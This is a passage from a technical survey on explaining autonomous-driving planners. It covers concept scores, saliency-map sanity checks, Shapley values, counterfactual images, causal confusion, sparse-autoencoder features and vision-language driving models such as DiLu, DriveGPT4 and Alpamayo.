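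Elsewhere, the robotaxi reliably stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver assumed that the cone was the reason. But the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, even though no vehicle was there. As a counterfactual test, the researchers removed the cone, and the robotaxi stopped in the same place. They also compared how the speed and the concept score changed over time with and without the cone. The differences were 1.12 for speed and 1.6 for the concept score, while randomly chosen events differed by more than 200 on average.

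The test clearly rules out the cone. Kenny and colleagues also conclude that the planner had wrongly detected a stopped vehicle, but the test does not establish this. They acknowledge that CW-Net can show that a scene resembles training scenes with a given label, but not why. An earlier version of their method compared the scene with specific past examples, and they suggest combining the two approaches.

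The robotaxi stopped safely every time it approached a cyclist, but the planner's score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout. The stops had given the driver good reason to think the planner was responding to cyclists. After noticing the low score, the driver began switching on self-driving at lower speeds.

A later analysis showed that the driver was right to be cautious. Perception had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no input for cyclists and chose trajectories that would have led to a collision. Separate, rule-based safety software overruled the planner and stopped the robotaxi each time, so the robotaxi passed the test despite the planner's serious fault.

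The low score warned of a possible problem, but only the analysis of the planner's inputs and trajectories showed what had happened. With an average recall of 77%, a classifier will sometimes miss a cyclist even when the planner takes one into account. Elsewhere, the preprint suggests that the training data may have contained too few cyclists or that the training method may have failed.

### What people learned from the concepts

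For the preprint, Kenny and colleagues recreated the three situations in an online study with 120 people. One group saw CW-Net's explanations and a control group saw generic ones. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the safety driver's mistaken first belief, for example that the cone had caused the stop. Agreement averaged 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 with generic ones. This is a very large effect, about 1.6 times the typical spread of ratings within a group.

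The explanations changed people's beliefs in the study, but this is weak evidence that people understood the planner. Anyone told that the car stopped because it was "close to another vehicle" is less likely to blame the passenger zone, whether or not the explanation is faithful. The driver's first belief was wrong in all three situations, so the study did not test whether the explanations might also lead people to abandon correct beliefs, which is a risk with so many false detections.

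The *Nature* version has different studies, which asked people to predict what the car would do. The Rundown reports that one involved nine experts from Motional and 30 nonexperts. Another, with 99 participants, compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. People predicted the car's behaviour better with the concepts, including during surprising events. This evidence is more useful because a safety driver needs to know what the car will do next.

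The larger study used recordings from public roads in Las Vegas, where a person, not the planner, was driving the car. The recordings don't show whether a safety driver would have intervened in time. On their project page, the researchers describe CW-Net as a proof of concept tested with one type of planner, and note that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages. Wrong explanations may also be harmful in themselves, since *What did my car say?* (2025) found that they lowered people's ratings of identical driving.

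### Are the explanations causally faithful?

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations "causally faithful" because the planner bases its final choice solely on the concept scores. The formula supports this, since *R*′ takes only those scores as input. Two candidates with identical scores must therefore get identical rewards, a kind of guarantee that few explanations of neural planners have.

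The guarantee covers only the planner's choice among its candidates. Tomov describes it more broadly, writing that if the car brakes, "it's because a given concept triggered it", but in the cyclist test the safety software triggered the braking rather than a concept. An investigator would therefore also need a record of whether another part of the car overruled the planner.

A more basic problem is that a score can determine the choice without measuring the concept it is named for. In one form of this problem, called information leakage, the concept scores carry information that their names do not express, and the rest of the model uses it. De Santis explains that because these models are trained to maximize performance, they may rely on concepts that nobody knows about.

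CW-Net drives almost exactly as well as the black box, which is a reason to suspect leakage. Suppose two candidate trajectories both keep the car behind the truck, one braking at 0.3 metres per second squared and the other at 0.5. "Slow vehicle ahead" is equally true of both, so if the scores recorded only whether each concept applied, the reward layer could not rank one above the other. To drive this well, CW-Net probably relies on scores that contain finer details about the trajectories. Some of these details may fit the concept names, since gentler braking brings the car closer to the truck, but the training does not ensure that they all do.

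The percentages can hide such details from the driver, because in Kenny and colleagues' design the reward layer receives the raw scores and a separate step converts them for display. With the conversion above, raw scores of 6 and 9 both appear as 100%. In the truck example, a rise from 6 to 9 in "slow vehicle ahead" would lower a candidate's reward by 3, which is more than the gap between the rewards for slowing down and changing lane. Raw scores of −8 and −5 both appear as less than 1%, so a concept that seems inactive can still affect the choice.

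Leakage is another possible explanation for the phantom stop. Scenes labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" presumably tend to end with the car braking. Because the embedding includes the candidate trajectory, the classifier could match many of these labels by responding to any trajectory that brakes. It would then detect most of the real cases and raise many false alarms, as the preprint's classifier did. The score would also peak just before the robotaxi stopped, with or without a cone. In that case, "approaching stopped vehicle" would mean little more than "about to brake", and the dashboard would describe the decision without explaining it.

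The published results do not show that this happened, but engineers could check by keeping the candidate trajectory fixed and adding or removing a stopped vehicle in the planner's input. If the score measures what it is named for, it should be higher with the vehicle than without it. They could then keep the scene fixed and compare a braking trajectory with one that keeps its speed. A large change in the score would suggest that it mostly reflects the braking.

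Reducing leakage usually means giving the model less information. De Santis and colleagues allow only five concepts per prediction, and suggest adding more concept layers to stop unwanted information from getting through. Engineers could also round every score to yes or no, which would remove the hidden detail. But two yes-or-no concepts have only four combinations, so a planner with dozens of candidates would often face ties. Ten concepts would allow 1,024 combinations, but candidates that differ only slightly in their braking might still have the same combination.

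### Asking "what if?"

Even accurate concept scores do not always show what the planner would have done in a different situation. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the car would have kept its speed if no stopped vehicle had been ahead. Setting "approaching stopped vehicle" to a low value and recalculating the reward is not enough if the stopped vehicle also caused a high score on "close to another vehicle". The engineer has to lower that score too. Otherwise, the test describes a scene in which the same vehicle is both absent and close.

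Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *From Black-box to Causal-box*, worked out when a model can answer such questions from observational data. They proved that it can do so if and only if

*T* ⊆ *W* ∪ *ND*(*W*)

Here *W* is the set of features that the question changes, *T* is the set that the model uses to predict, and *ND*(*W*) is the set that changing *W* would not affect. Every feature the model uses must either be in *W* or be unaffected by changing *W*.

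In the example, *W* contains only "approaching stopped vehicle". A planner that also uses "close to another vehicle" fails the condition, because removing the stopped vehicle changes how close the car is to others. A planner that uses "approaching stopped vehicle" and "wet road" passes, because the road stays equally wet. Whether a planner passes depends on the question. The first planner could still pass for a question about a wet road if neither of its two vehicle concepts depended on the weather, but in practice both might, because people drive differently in rain.

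Hwang and colleagues conclude that black boxes never meet the condition, and that standard concept-based models cannot be used to answer "what if" questions about their own behavior either. Engineers can choose concepts that meet the condition for the questions they care about most, without knowing every causal link between the concepts. But they may have to leave out a useful concept such as "close to another vehicle".

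*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes arranging the concepts according to a model of what causes what. A change to "approaching stopped vehicle" could then carry through to "close to another vehicle". The approach also addresses ordinary concept models' failure to distinguish real causes from coincidences in the data. For example, if human drivers often slowed near cyclists because the roads there were narrow, a planner might learn to slow for the cyclist and ignore the road's width. The answers would still depend on whether the causal model was right.

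Engineers can often avoid the problem for a self-driving car by changing the scene instead of the concept scores. The limit that Hwang and colleagues prove applies to answers calculated from existing observations. In a simulator, an engineer can remove the stopped vehicle and rerun the whole planner, so every concept score changes as it would have on the road. This also works for a planner with no concept layer.

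## Explaining a black-box driver from its images and inputs

Most neural planners have no concept layer, but engineers can still study a trained network by calculating how strongly each part of its input affected a decision, or by searching for a change to the input that would have reversed the decision.

### Heat maps from gradients

The simplest heat map measures how sensitive a decision is to each pixel:

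*E*(*x*) = ∂*S*/∂*x*

Here *x* is the list of pixel values and *S* is the network's output, such as its score for "slow down". The gradient ∂*S*/∂*x* is the rate at which the score changes as each pixel changes slightly. Software calculates it for all the pixels at once and colours those with the largest values. A bright patch on the truck means that slightly different truck pixels would give a different score. It doesn't mean that the car would keep its speed if the truck were removed, because that is a large change.

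Gradients can also miss the cause of a decision. Suppose the truck is so close that the score for "slow down" has reached its maximum. Making the truck slightly darker has no effect, so the truck stays dark on the heat map although it is the only reason for braking. A method called integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline image *x*₀, such as a black one, and blending in the real image step by step:

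*E*(*x*) = (*x* − *x*₀) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x*₀ + α(*x* − *x*₀))/∂*x* dα

Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image to the input image, including those from before the score reached its maximum. Two other variants are common. GradCAM calculates gradients for the last convolutional layer, where each unit covers a whole patch of the image. Guided Backprop discards negative values on the way back through the network, which produces crisp outlines.

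Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image-recognition networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change completely. The plain gradient and GradCAM maps did change, but the Guided Backprop maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. Maps from Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with Guided Backprop, also barely changed.

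Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random, but the pattern of which pixels counted for the decision and which counted against it lost all resemblance to the original almost immediately. Someone looking only at the brightness would have missed this change. The outline survives because the formula multiplies the gradient by the image. Adebayo and colleagues got strikingly similar pictures from an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any trained network. A sharp outline of the truck on a heat map may therefore reflect only the edges in the image, not what the network used to make its decision.

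Later studies qualify these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave the gradients unmodified do respond to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the original test confounds the effect of the network with other factors, and describes tasks on which Guided Backprop does as well as plain gradients. The test is also easy to pass, since even a map of meaningless speckles would pass if the speckles depended on the weights.

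### Attention maps and the masking test

Some networks produce a map as part of their own calculation. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, brought this approach to driving with a network that predicts steering from a front camera:

1. The network divides the image into a grid of 10 by 20 locations and describes each with 64 numbers.
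2. An attention component gives each location a weight. The 200 weights add up to 1.
3. The network multiplies each description by its weight and predicts the steering from the results.

The weights form an attention map when drawn over the image. Steering was about as accurate with attention as without it. On recordings from the company Comma.ai, the average steering error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees with attention, depending on a training setting, and 2.54 degrees without it.

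The weights in an attention map affect what the network does next, which makes the map seem more trustworthy than a heat map calculated afterwards. But a high weight shows only that the network passed information about a location to its later layers, which may not use it. Kim and Canny give the example of trees and bushes where road signs commonly stand. The attention component has to pass on information about them so that later layers can determine whether there is a sign.

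They therefore added a counterfactual test. Their software grouped the bright areas of each map into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time in the camera image, and measured whether the steering prediction got worse. On two sets of recordings, 62% and 58% of the blobs made no measurable difference, and the software removed them from the maps.

Masking tests can also discard regions that the network uses. If the left and right lane markings each give the network enough information to steer, blacking out only one doesn't change the steering, so the test discards both. A black patch is also unlike anything the camera sees on the road, so the network may be reacting to the patch rather than to the missing object.

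*Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) added the same kind of attention to ChauffeurNet, another driving network, and found the attention maps too vague to make the network more interpretable.

### Dividing a decision among the planner's inputs

A planner that receives a list of objects instead of pixels allows a more precise question, namely how much each object contributed to the decision. Shapley values are a common way to answer it. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each input makes when it arrives:

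φᵢ = average over all orders of [*v*(earlier inputs and *i*) − *v*(earlier inputs)]

Here *v* is the planner's output when it receives only the inputs in brackets. Suppose a black-box planner brakes at 0.3 metres per second squared in the truck scene. An engineer removes one or both of the other vehicles from its input and records the braking:

| Vehicles in the planner's input | Braking (m/s²) |
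|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Faster car on the left only | 0 |
| Truck only | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.3 |

With only the truck present, the car eases off a little before it pulls out to pass. There are two possible orders:

- If the truck comes first, it adds 0.1 and the car on the left then adds 0.2.
- If the car on the left comes first, it adds 0 and the truck then adds 0.3.

The truck's Shapley value is the average of 0.1 and 0.3, which is 0.2. The other car's is the average of 0.2 and 0, which is 0.1. Together they account for all of the braking, as Shapley values always do when the output with no inputs is zero.

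A second planner might brake at 0.2 for any truck ahead and add 0.1 for any car on the left, whether or not the other vehicle is there. Its Shapley values in this scene would be the same as the first planner's. But if the truck were gone, the second planner would still brake for the car on the left, and the first would not. Only the table shows this difference, so an engineer should read it when there are just two vehicles.

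The table needs 2ⁿ rows for *n* inputs, so it quickly grows too large. The 19 numbers that the Interstate 94 trees received would need 524,288 rows. Engineers therefore use approximations such as SHAP.

Removing an input is also ambiguous when the input is a measurement. Software can delete a whole truck, but to delete the truck's speed while keeping its distance, it has to substitute another speed. A speed of zero makes the truck a stationary obstacle, while 30 metres per second makes it as fast as the self-driving car and almost irrelevant. The speed's Shapley value depends on which substitute is used, so an explanation that doesn't report it is incomplete.

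### The smallest change that reverses the decision

Unlike a heat map, counterfactual images can show whether a traffic light influenced the car by being red or simply by being there, because they show a similar scene in which the model decides differently.

Searching directly for the smallest change to the pixels does not work. It usually finds an adversarial example, a pattern too faint for people to see that nevertheless reverses the decision. Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues (2022), in *STEEX*, avoid this by searching only among realistic images that a generator network can draw:

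1. One network labels the regions of the scene, such as road, cars and traffic lights.
2. Another describes the appearance of each kind of region in a list of numbers, *z*₀.
3. The search adjusts these numbers until the decision changes, while keeping the adjustment small.

In the last step, the search minimises

*L*(*M*(*G*(*z*)), *y*) + λ‖*z* − *z*₀‖²

*G* generates an image from the adjusted numbers *z*, and *M* is the model under study. *L* is large when *M* does not make the desired decision *y*, and λ sets the penalty for changing the scene.

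Jacob and colleagues applied this to a network that decides from one image whether a car can move forward or must stop. Many of the changes were reassuring, such as a traffic light turning green or the brake lights of the vehicle ahead going out, but others exposed faults. When the search could alter only the traffic lights, turning them green made the network choose "move forward" even with a stopped car blocking the way. Red or green gleams on the fronts of buildings could also reverse the decision. A heat map might have highlighted the buildings, but it would not have shown that their colour was the problem.

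STEEX keeps every object in its place. In the truck scene, it could switch on the truck's brake lights but not move the truck, so it could not show that the distance mattered. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removes this restriction with a generator that builds the scene from up to 40 blobs, each with its own position, size, shape, angle and appearance. The search can move, add or remove objects. It penalises the sum of the absolute changes, which favours altering a few objects over altering everything slightly.

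Zemni and colleagues also tested whether these images help people understand a model. They trained a network to decide whether a car could turn right, and deliberately flawed it so that cars on the left also influenced its answer. Forty people studied examples of its decisions, and half of these people also saw counterfactual images. On new scenes, those who had seen the images predicted the network's answer correctly 70% of the time. The others were correct 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. When asked what they had learned about the network, 65% of those who had seen the images mentioned the left side, and none of the others did.

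A third of the people with counterfactual images still missed the flaw. Zablocki, who worked on both methods, presents a follow-up, GIFT, that relies less on people noticing patterns. A vision-language model describes the differences in many pairs of images, and a language model proposes general explanations, such as "dense traffic in the left lane". Image-editing software then adds or removes that traffic in other scenes to measure how often the decision changes. With these explanations, detection of the planted flaw rose to 100%.

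The networks in these studies take a single image and either classify it or, in one test of OCTET, mark which parts of the road are drivable. Both tasks are much simpler than choosing a trajectory. The generator must also redraw the whole scene before changing it, and small errors in the redrawing can alter parts that the search was supposed to leave alone. A counterfactual image is therefore faithful only in the sense that the model decides differently on it. A person may still misjudge which visible difference changed the decision.

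### Braking because the brake light is on

A network trained by imitation can learn to respond to the effects of an action as if they were its causes. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. If the camera image includes the dashboard, the network can learn to brake when the light is on.

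In recordings, this rule works very well. If a driver brakes for three seconds and the camera takes ten images a second, the light is already on in about 29 of the 30 braking images. On the road, the rule fails completely because the light comes on only after the car brakes, so a network that brakes only when the light is on never starts braking. Covering the dashboard removes the misleading cue, and the network drives better even though it has less information.

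Testing on further recordings does not expose the fault, because the light and the braking occur together in those recordings too. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of both the expert's braking and the light.

The car's own recent movement can mislead a network in the same way. De Haan and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, in which two networks learned to drive and differed only in that one had a record of the car's past positions. That network predicted the expert's actions better in demonstrations it had not trained on. When it drove, however, it covered 145 units of distance, compared with 269 for the other network, and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, although the collision figures varied widely.

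A heat map from a method that passes the sanity checks would probably show the dashboard light as a bright patch, which an engineer would immediately find suspicious. Past movement is much harder to spot because it has no location in the image. Suppose the car keeps braking behind the truck mainly because it was already braking. A heat map scaled to the most influential pixel in the camera image could still highlight the truck, since the truck may be the most influential part of the image even if the image hardly affects the decision.

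Shapley values could show the influence of past speed if the engineer included it among the inputs. A counterfactual test is more direct. The engineer edits the image to turn off the dashboard light, or replaces the recorded slowing with a constant speed, and checks whether the network still brakes.

De Haan and colleagues use interventions both to find the fault and to remove it. They train one network while hiding random combinations of inputs, so it learns a separate policy for every combination. They then let these policies drive and keep the combination that earns the most reward. They can also choose the combination by having an expert label the scenes on which the policies disagree most, which takes far fewer labels than DAgger.

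### Training a network to have clearer heat maps

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, try to make a network's heat maps more informative by changing how it learns. They started with TCP, an end-to-end network that drives from a single front camera. Inside it are many feature maps, grids that record where in the image a learned pattern appears. Several maps may respond to the same place, so the researchers added a term to the training objective that rewards them for spreading out:

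*L* = −Σ max(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ)

The sum runs over all positions in the grid, and *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the strengths of the *n* maps at each position. Scaling limits each map's total strength to 1. The sum of the maxima is about 1 if two equally active maps both concentrate on the truck, and about 2 if one concentrates on the truck and the other on the left lane. Training minimises *L*, so it favours the second arrangement.

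The new network drove better in the CARLA simulator. These are averages over five test runs on one set of routes:

| Measure | TCP | With the added term |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score (out of 100) | 53.1 | 61.9 |
| Share of the route completed | 88.4% | 98.4% |
| Red lights run per km | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Collisions with fixed objects per km | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Collisions with vehicles per km | 0.09 | 0.07 |
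| Stop sign violations per km | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn attribute the worse result on stop signs to speed, because the original network drove so hesitantly that it often met the simulator's stopping rule by accident. On CARLA's public leaderboard, the two networks had the same rate of stop sign violations, and the driving score rose from 58.6 to 70.7.

The evidence that the network became more interpretable is much weaker. The researchers compared its heat maps with the outlines of pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. Across four simulated towns, the share of these objects that the maps covered rose from 6–9% to 27–33%, but the share of the highlighted area that fell on them stayed at 1–2%. The highlighted area must therefore have grown considerably too, and a larger area can cover more of the objects without explaining the network's decisions any better.

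The maps are also only loosely related to the steering. They come from EigenCam, which finds the dominant pattern in the network's image features without calculating that pattern's effect on the output. Based on the paper's correlations, the strength of the new maps accounts for 1.5% and 3.5% of the variation in the network's two steering signals.

The driving results also depend heavily on the weight of the added term. Of the six weights that Mirzaie and Rosenhahn tried, only two gave a higher driving score than the original network, and one gave a score of just 43. They describe the link between interpretability and fewer infractions as a correlation, and the results do not support a stronger claim. Spreading out the feature maps may improve driving for reasons unrelated to whether people can understand them.

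### Features inside end-to-end models

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) look for meaningful features inside two recent end-to-end models, GTRS and iPad. Both models score many candidate trajectories. Just before scoring, they represent each candidate as a list of numbers, *x*. Each number usually mixes several unrelated things, so reading the numbers one by one reveals little.

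The researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few learned features:

*x* ≈ *Dz*

*D* is a dictionary with one pattern for each feature, and *z* is the amount of each pattern present. The version chosen for GTRS allows at most 64 of its 256 features to be active at once. The rewritten list preserved 99.5% of the variation in the original.

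In a concept layer like CW-Net's, engineers choose the names first and train the network to match them, but here people name existing features by looking at the scenes in which each is most active. Several features responded to a car ahead and differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type or colour. Another responded to yellow road markings at left turns. To find out what a feature does, Motzkus and Bernhard set it to its average value and measured how the model's separate scores for progress, collisions, traffic lights and other criteria changed.

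One "car ahead" feature influenced GTRS's traffic-light score. The researchers suggest that the model learned a spurious correlation, since a car close ahead often means a junction or a red light. The shortcut did little visible harm on the benchmark, where the model's trajectories complied with traffic lights more than 99.8% of the time, but it could matter more at a red light with no car waiting.

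In iPad, removing the rear camera image changed none of the features, so the model apparently did not use that camera. This matters when deciding whether to trust such a model to change lanes in front of a faster car, and a heat map of the front camera could not show it.

Motzkus and Bernhard then switched off three features in GTRS. This raised the overall score on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded scenes, from 0.496 to 0.593. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 0.918 to 0.972, and the score for staying on the drivable area rose from 0.746 to 0.875. The progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so the edited model was safer partly because it drove more cautiously.

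The edit improved the model but did not explain its behavior. The researchers chose one of the three features because it had a negative influence on several scores, and the other two because they were closely correlated with it. They do not identify what any of the three represents. Switching off three other features would show whether the choice of features mattered, or whether many such disturbances make the model more cautious.

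The autoencoder also changes the model it is meant to explain. Inserting it lowered GTRS's score from 0.524 to 0.496 before any editing. The features are part of the process that chooses the trajectory only if engineers leave the autoencoder in; otherwise, they describe a close copy of the model that drives.

The names people give to the features are uncertain too. Motzkus and Bernhard use heat maps for individual features as extra evidence, but warn that these can be deceptive. A feature may represent the weather, the lighting or the car's own speed, none of which has a particular place in the image. Whatever the feature represents, the structure of the image network in GTRS also tends to produce high values in the centre of the map, where the truck would be on a straight motorway.

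## Driving models that state their reasons in words

With heat maps and internal features, people have to work out what a bright patch or a group of similar scenes means. A driving model that writes "slowing down because the truck ahead is slower and the left lane is occupied" is much easier to understand. How much the sentence explains depends on whether it is a caption added after the decision or an input to the planner. Newer designs usually place the text closer to the step that chooses the action, but the car can still act without relying on it.

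### Captions for a driving network

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, distinguish introspective explanations, which draw on the internal state of the driving network, from rationalisations, which only justify its behaviour afterwards. Their system has two parts:

1. A controller takes the four latest camera images and the car's own motion. It gives each region of the image an attention weight, then predicts the acceleration and change of course.
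2. A generator takes the video and the controller's two predictions and writes a description with a reason, such as "the car slows down" and "because the light is red".

In the strongly aligned version, the generator receives image features already weighted by the controller's attention. In the weakly aligned version, it has its own attention map, and training penalises differences between the two maps. The rationalising version also has its own map, but without the penalty, which is

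*D* = Σ αᵢ (log αᵢ − log βᵢ)

Here αᵢ is the controller's weight for region *i* and βᵢ is the generator's. Suppose the controller gives the truck a weight of 0.8 and the left lane 0.2. *D* is 0 if the generator uses the same weights, 0.19 if it weights the two equally and 0.83 if it swaps them. Training therefore pushes the generator to give the truck more weight, but it doesn't ensure that the sentence names the right fact about the truck, such as its speed rather than its brake lights.

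Kim and colleagues trained the controller first and left it unchanged while they trained the generator. The text therefore never affects the driving, and even the introspective explanations are post-hoc.

The training sentences come from BDD-X, a dataset the team built from 77 hours of driving video. Annotators watched the videos, imagined themselves as driving instructors, and wrote down what each driver did and why. They could only infer the drivers' reasons, so the training examples are themselves rationalisations, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

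People then rated the generated text for 250 video clips. At least two of three judges accepted the reason in 66.0% of clips with weak alignment, 64.0% with rationalisation and 62.4% with strong alignment. The best and worst versions differ by only nine clips, which is little evidence that alignment produces more convincing reasons. The judges accepted more than 90% of the descriptions in every version, so the system was much better at describing what the car did than at explaining why.

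These ratings measure plausibility, which may conflict with faithfulness. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong alignment scored lowest because the controller also attends to places where a stop sign might be. A generator made to attend to the same places may mention a sign that isn't there.

### Deciding in words from remembered cases

DiLu, the slower system in the comparison with ADRD, writes its reasons before it acts. Wen, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *DiLu*, describe these steps:

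1. A program turns the simulated traffic into text that gives each vehicle's position, speed and acceleration.
2. The software searches a memory of earlier scenes for the most similar descriptions and retrieves the reasoning and decision stored with each.
3. The language model GPT-3.5 receives the description and the retrieved cases. It writes out its reasoning, then a number that stands for one of five actions.
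4. A decoder sends that action to the simulated car.

After a crash, another language model, GPT-4, identifies the bad decision and writes a corrected version for the memory.

DiLu depends on its memory of past cases. Without retrieved cases, the median run ended in a collision after fewer than 5 of the 30 decisions. With 40 stored cases and five retrieved for each decision, the car completed almost every run. In a separate comparison, DiLu completed 70% of runs, and a reinforcement learning method trained on 600,000 practice runs completed 69%. In denser traffic on a wider road, DiLu still completed 35%, while the other method's performance fell by 85%.

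GPT-3.5 writes the action number after its reasoning, so the reasoning can influence the action. But GPT-3.5 can also still use the scene description and the retrieved cases. If all the retrieved cases end in "slow down", it could copy that action regardless of the reasons it wrote. An engineer should therefore read the retrieved cases along with the reasoning.

### Text and control from one network

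*DriveGPT4* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the written scene description with video. Its network takes a question and eight images from a front camera, and a language model writes the answer. The model also writes the car's next speed and turning angle as numbers in a sentence.

In one example, the car is moving at 2.15 metres per second. A user asks what the car is doing, why, and how fast it will go next. The network outputs that the car is slowing to a stop, "since the light ahead became red", and that the next speed is 2.09. The three answers agree, but they respond to separate questions, and a user can request the speed without a reason. The control values therefore do not depend on an explanation. The speed and the explanation may agree because both come from the same images.

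The network learned its explanations from BDD-X and from 40,000 answers written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT received captions, control values and the positions of detected objects, but not the video. In one answer, ChatGPT wrote that the driver made sure the road was clear before accelerating, although its data recorded only that the road was clear. A network trained on such answers learns to describe drivers as careful without evidence that they were.

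Adding ChatGPT answers to the training data reduced the typical error in predicted speed from 1.69 to 1.30 metres per second. Training on language can therefore improve control even if the car never uses explanations while driving. Xu and colleagues tested the network only in open loop, so the effect on actual driving is unknown.

### Alpamayo: text as an input to the trajectory

NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for self-driving cars, connects the text to the action more directly in its Alpamayo models. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the design:

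1. A vision-language model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion.
2. It writes a "chain of causation", usually one to three sentences that state a decision and its causes, such as moving right to avoid construction barriers.
3. A second network, the action expert, uses the images, the motion and the text to produce 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, which determine the trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds.

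The action expert is a diffusion model, which starts with random numbers and turns them into a plan in small steps:

*a*ₜ₊δ = *a*ₜ + δ *v*(*a*ₜ, *o*, *r*)

Here *a* is the list of accelerations and curvatures, *v* is the change the network calculates, *o* is the images and past motion, and *r* is the text. With δ = 0.2, there are five steps. If one acceleration starts at 0.7 and *v* is −1.0 at every step, each step subtracts 0.2 and the result is −0.3, the gentle braking that keeps the car behind the truck.

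The formula also allows the bypass, because *v* depends on *o* as well as *r*. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), every layer of the action expert has access to the stored representations of the images, the prompt, the car's past motion and the reasoning. The action expert could therefore learn to plan from the images without using the text. Only experiments that change the text can show how much it does this.

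Even if the action expert uses the text, the text also leaves some of the plan unexplained. The same images and text can lead to different trajectories, depending on the random starting numbers. "Slowing for the truck" fits both a plan that brakes at 0.3 metres per second squared and one that brakes at 0.5, so it cannot explain the choice between them.

NVIDIA trained the model on 700,000 labelled video segments to write these chains. Human annotators or a language model chose at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list, and named only causes visible in the two seconds before the decision. This rule excluded filler such as "sunny weather" and events that had not yet happened. The labels are still an observer's account of a recorded drive, as in BDD-X.

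Learning to write reasons improved the driving. On difficult recordings, the average displacement error of the best of six trajectories fell from 0.99 to 0.87 metres. In 75 simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 11% of runs instead of 17%. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, well within the margin of error. The comparison doesn't show whether the gains came from writing the text while driving or from what the network learned in training. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey by NVIDIA researchers, suggests that written reasoning may be most useful during training.

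### What language adds to a tree

A language model may already have learned from its training text that a driver should keep back from a truck about to lose its cargo, an example from Wen and colleagues. Nobody has to write a rule for this, as they would for a decision tree. A driving vision-language-action (VLA) model, which also takes in camera images, could output "mattress coming loose on the truck, increasing the gap", or mention a police officer's raised palm.

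DiLu could not do this itself, because its scene descriptions contain only positions, speeds and accelerations.

Language can also express how a situation is changing. In one Alpamayo-R1 example, two pedestrians are leaving the car's path. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote only that the car was waiting at the junction and yielding to pedestrians. Afterward, it wrote that the car would wait for them to clear the path and then accelerate.

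Some of these models also answer questions. DriveGPT4 takes free-form questions about the scene, and NVIDIA's updated 10-billion-parameter model, *Alpamayo-R1.5*, added question answering in March 2026. A passenger could ask why the car isn't overtaking the truck. However, an answer written after the car has chosen its trajectory cannot have influenced that choice, even if the original chain of causation did.

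Differences in meaning do not always matter for driving. Tang and colleagues point out that a rubbish bin and a stalled car are very different in language, but a self-driving car has to avoid both. It matters more whether an obstacle is three metres ahead or thirty, and a sentence often leaves out the distance.

### Fluent descriptions of the wrong scene

A language model can reason sensibly from a false premise. In *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) showed OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4V a road scene with a delivery truck ahead. The model wrongly placed the car in "the rightmost lane" and recommended turning right. When asked to consider four possible actions, it gave reasons for all of them. It called slowing down the safest immediate action, then called turning right the safest option.

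Newer models are far more capable, so this example is weak evidence of how often they make such mistakes. It does show one advantage of stated reasoning, because an engineer could compare "rightmost lane" with a map and find the false premise. A trajectory alone would have shown only the right turn.

Hu and colleagues responded by having the language model describe the scene instead of choosing the action. A separate object detector locates the objects the model mentions, and another network combines the images and descriptions to choose the action. The researchers also found errors in human explanations. One label in an existing dataset gave "traffic light is green" as a reason, although no light was visible.

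A model can have high overall accuracy and still often leave things out of its descriptions. *Hierarchical Question-Answering for Driving Scene Understanding Using Vision-Language Models* (Mohamud, Baek and Han, 2025) trained a small model to answer 41 questions about scenes on a university campus. The model was right 94.8% of the time overall, but only 67.1% of the time when the correct answer was "yes". Many questions did not apply to a given scene, and the model was almost always right about those, which raised its overall accuracy.

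The software builds its description from the "yes" answers, so errors in those answers matter most to a reader. In one test on a car, it described the car as approaching a junction when the car was already inside the junction. This model only describes the scene, but a planner that relied on the same description might look for a place to stop in the middle of the junction.

### How long a reason takes to write

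A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. The car therefore has to wait longer for a longer explanation. *Alpamayo-R1* gives these times on a powerful workstation chip:

| Stage | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| Encode the images | 3.4 |
| Process all the inputs | 16.5 |
| Write 40 tokens of reasoning | 70 |
| Generate the trajectory | 8.8 |
| Total | 99 |

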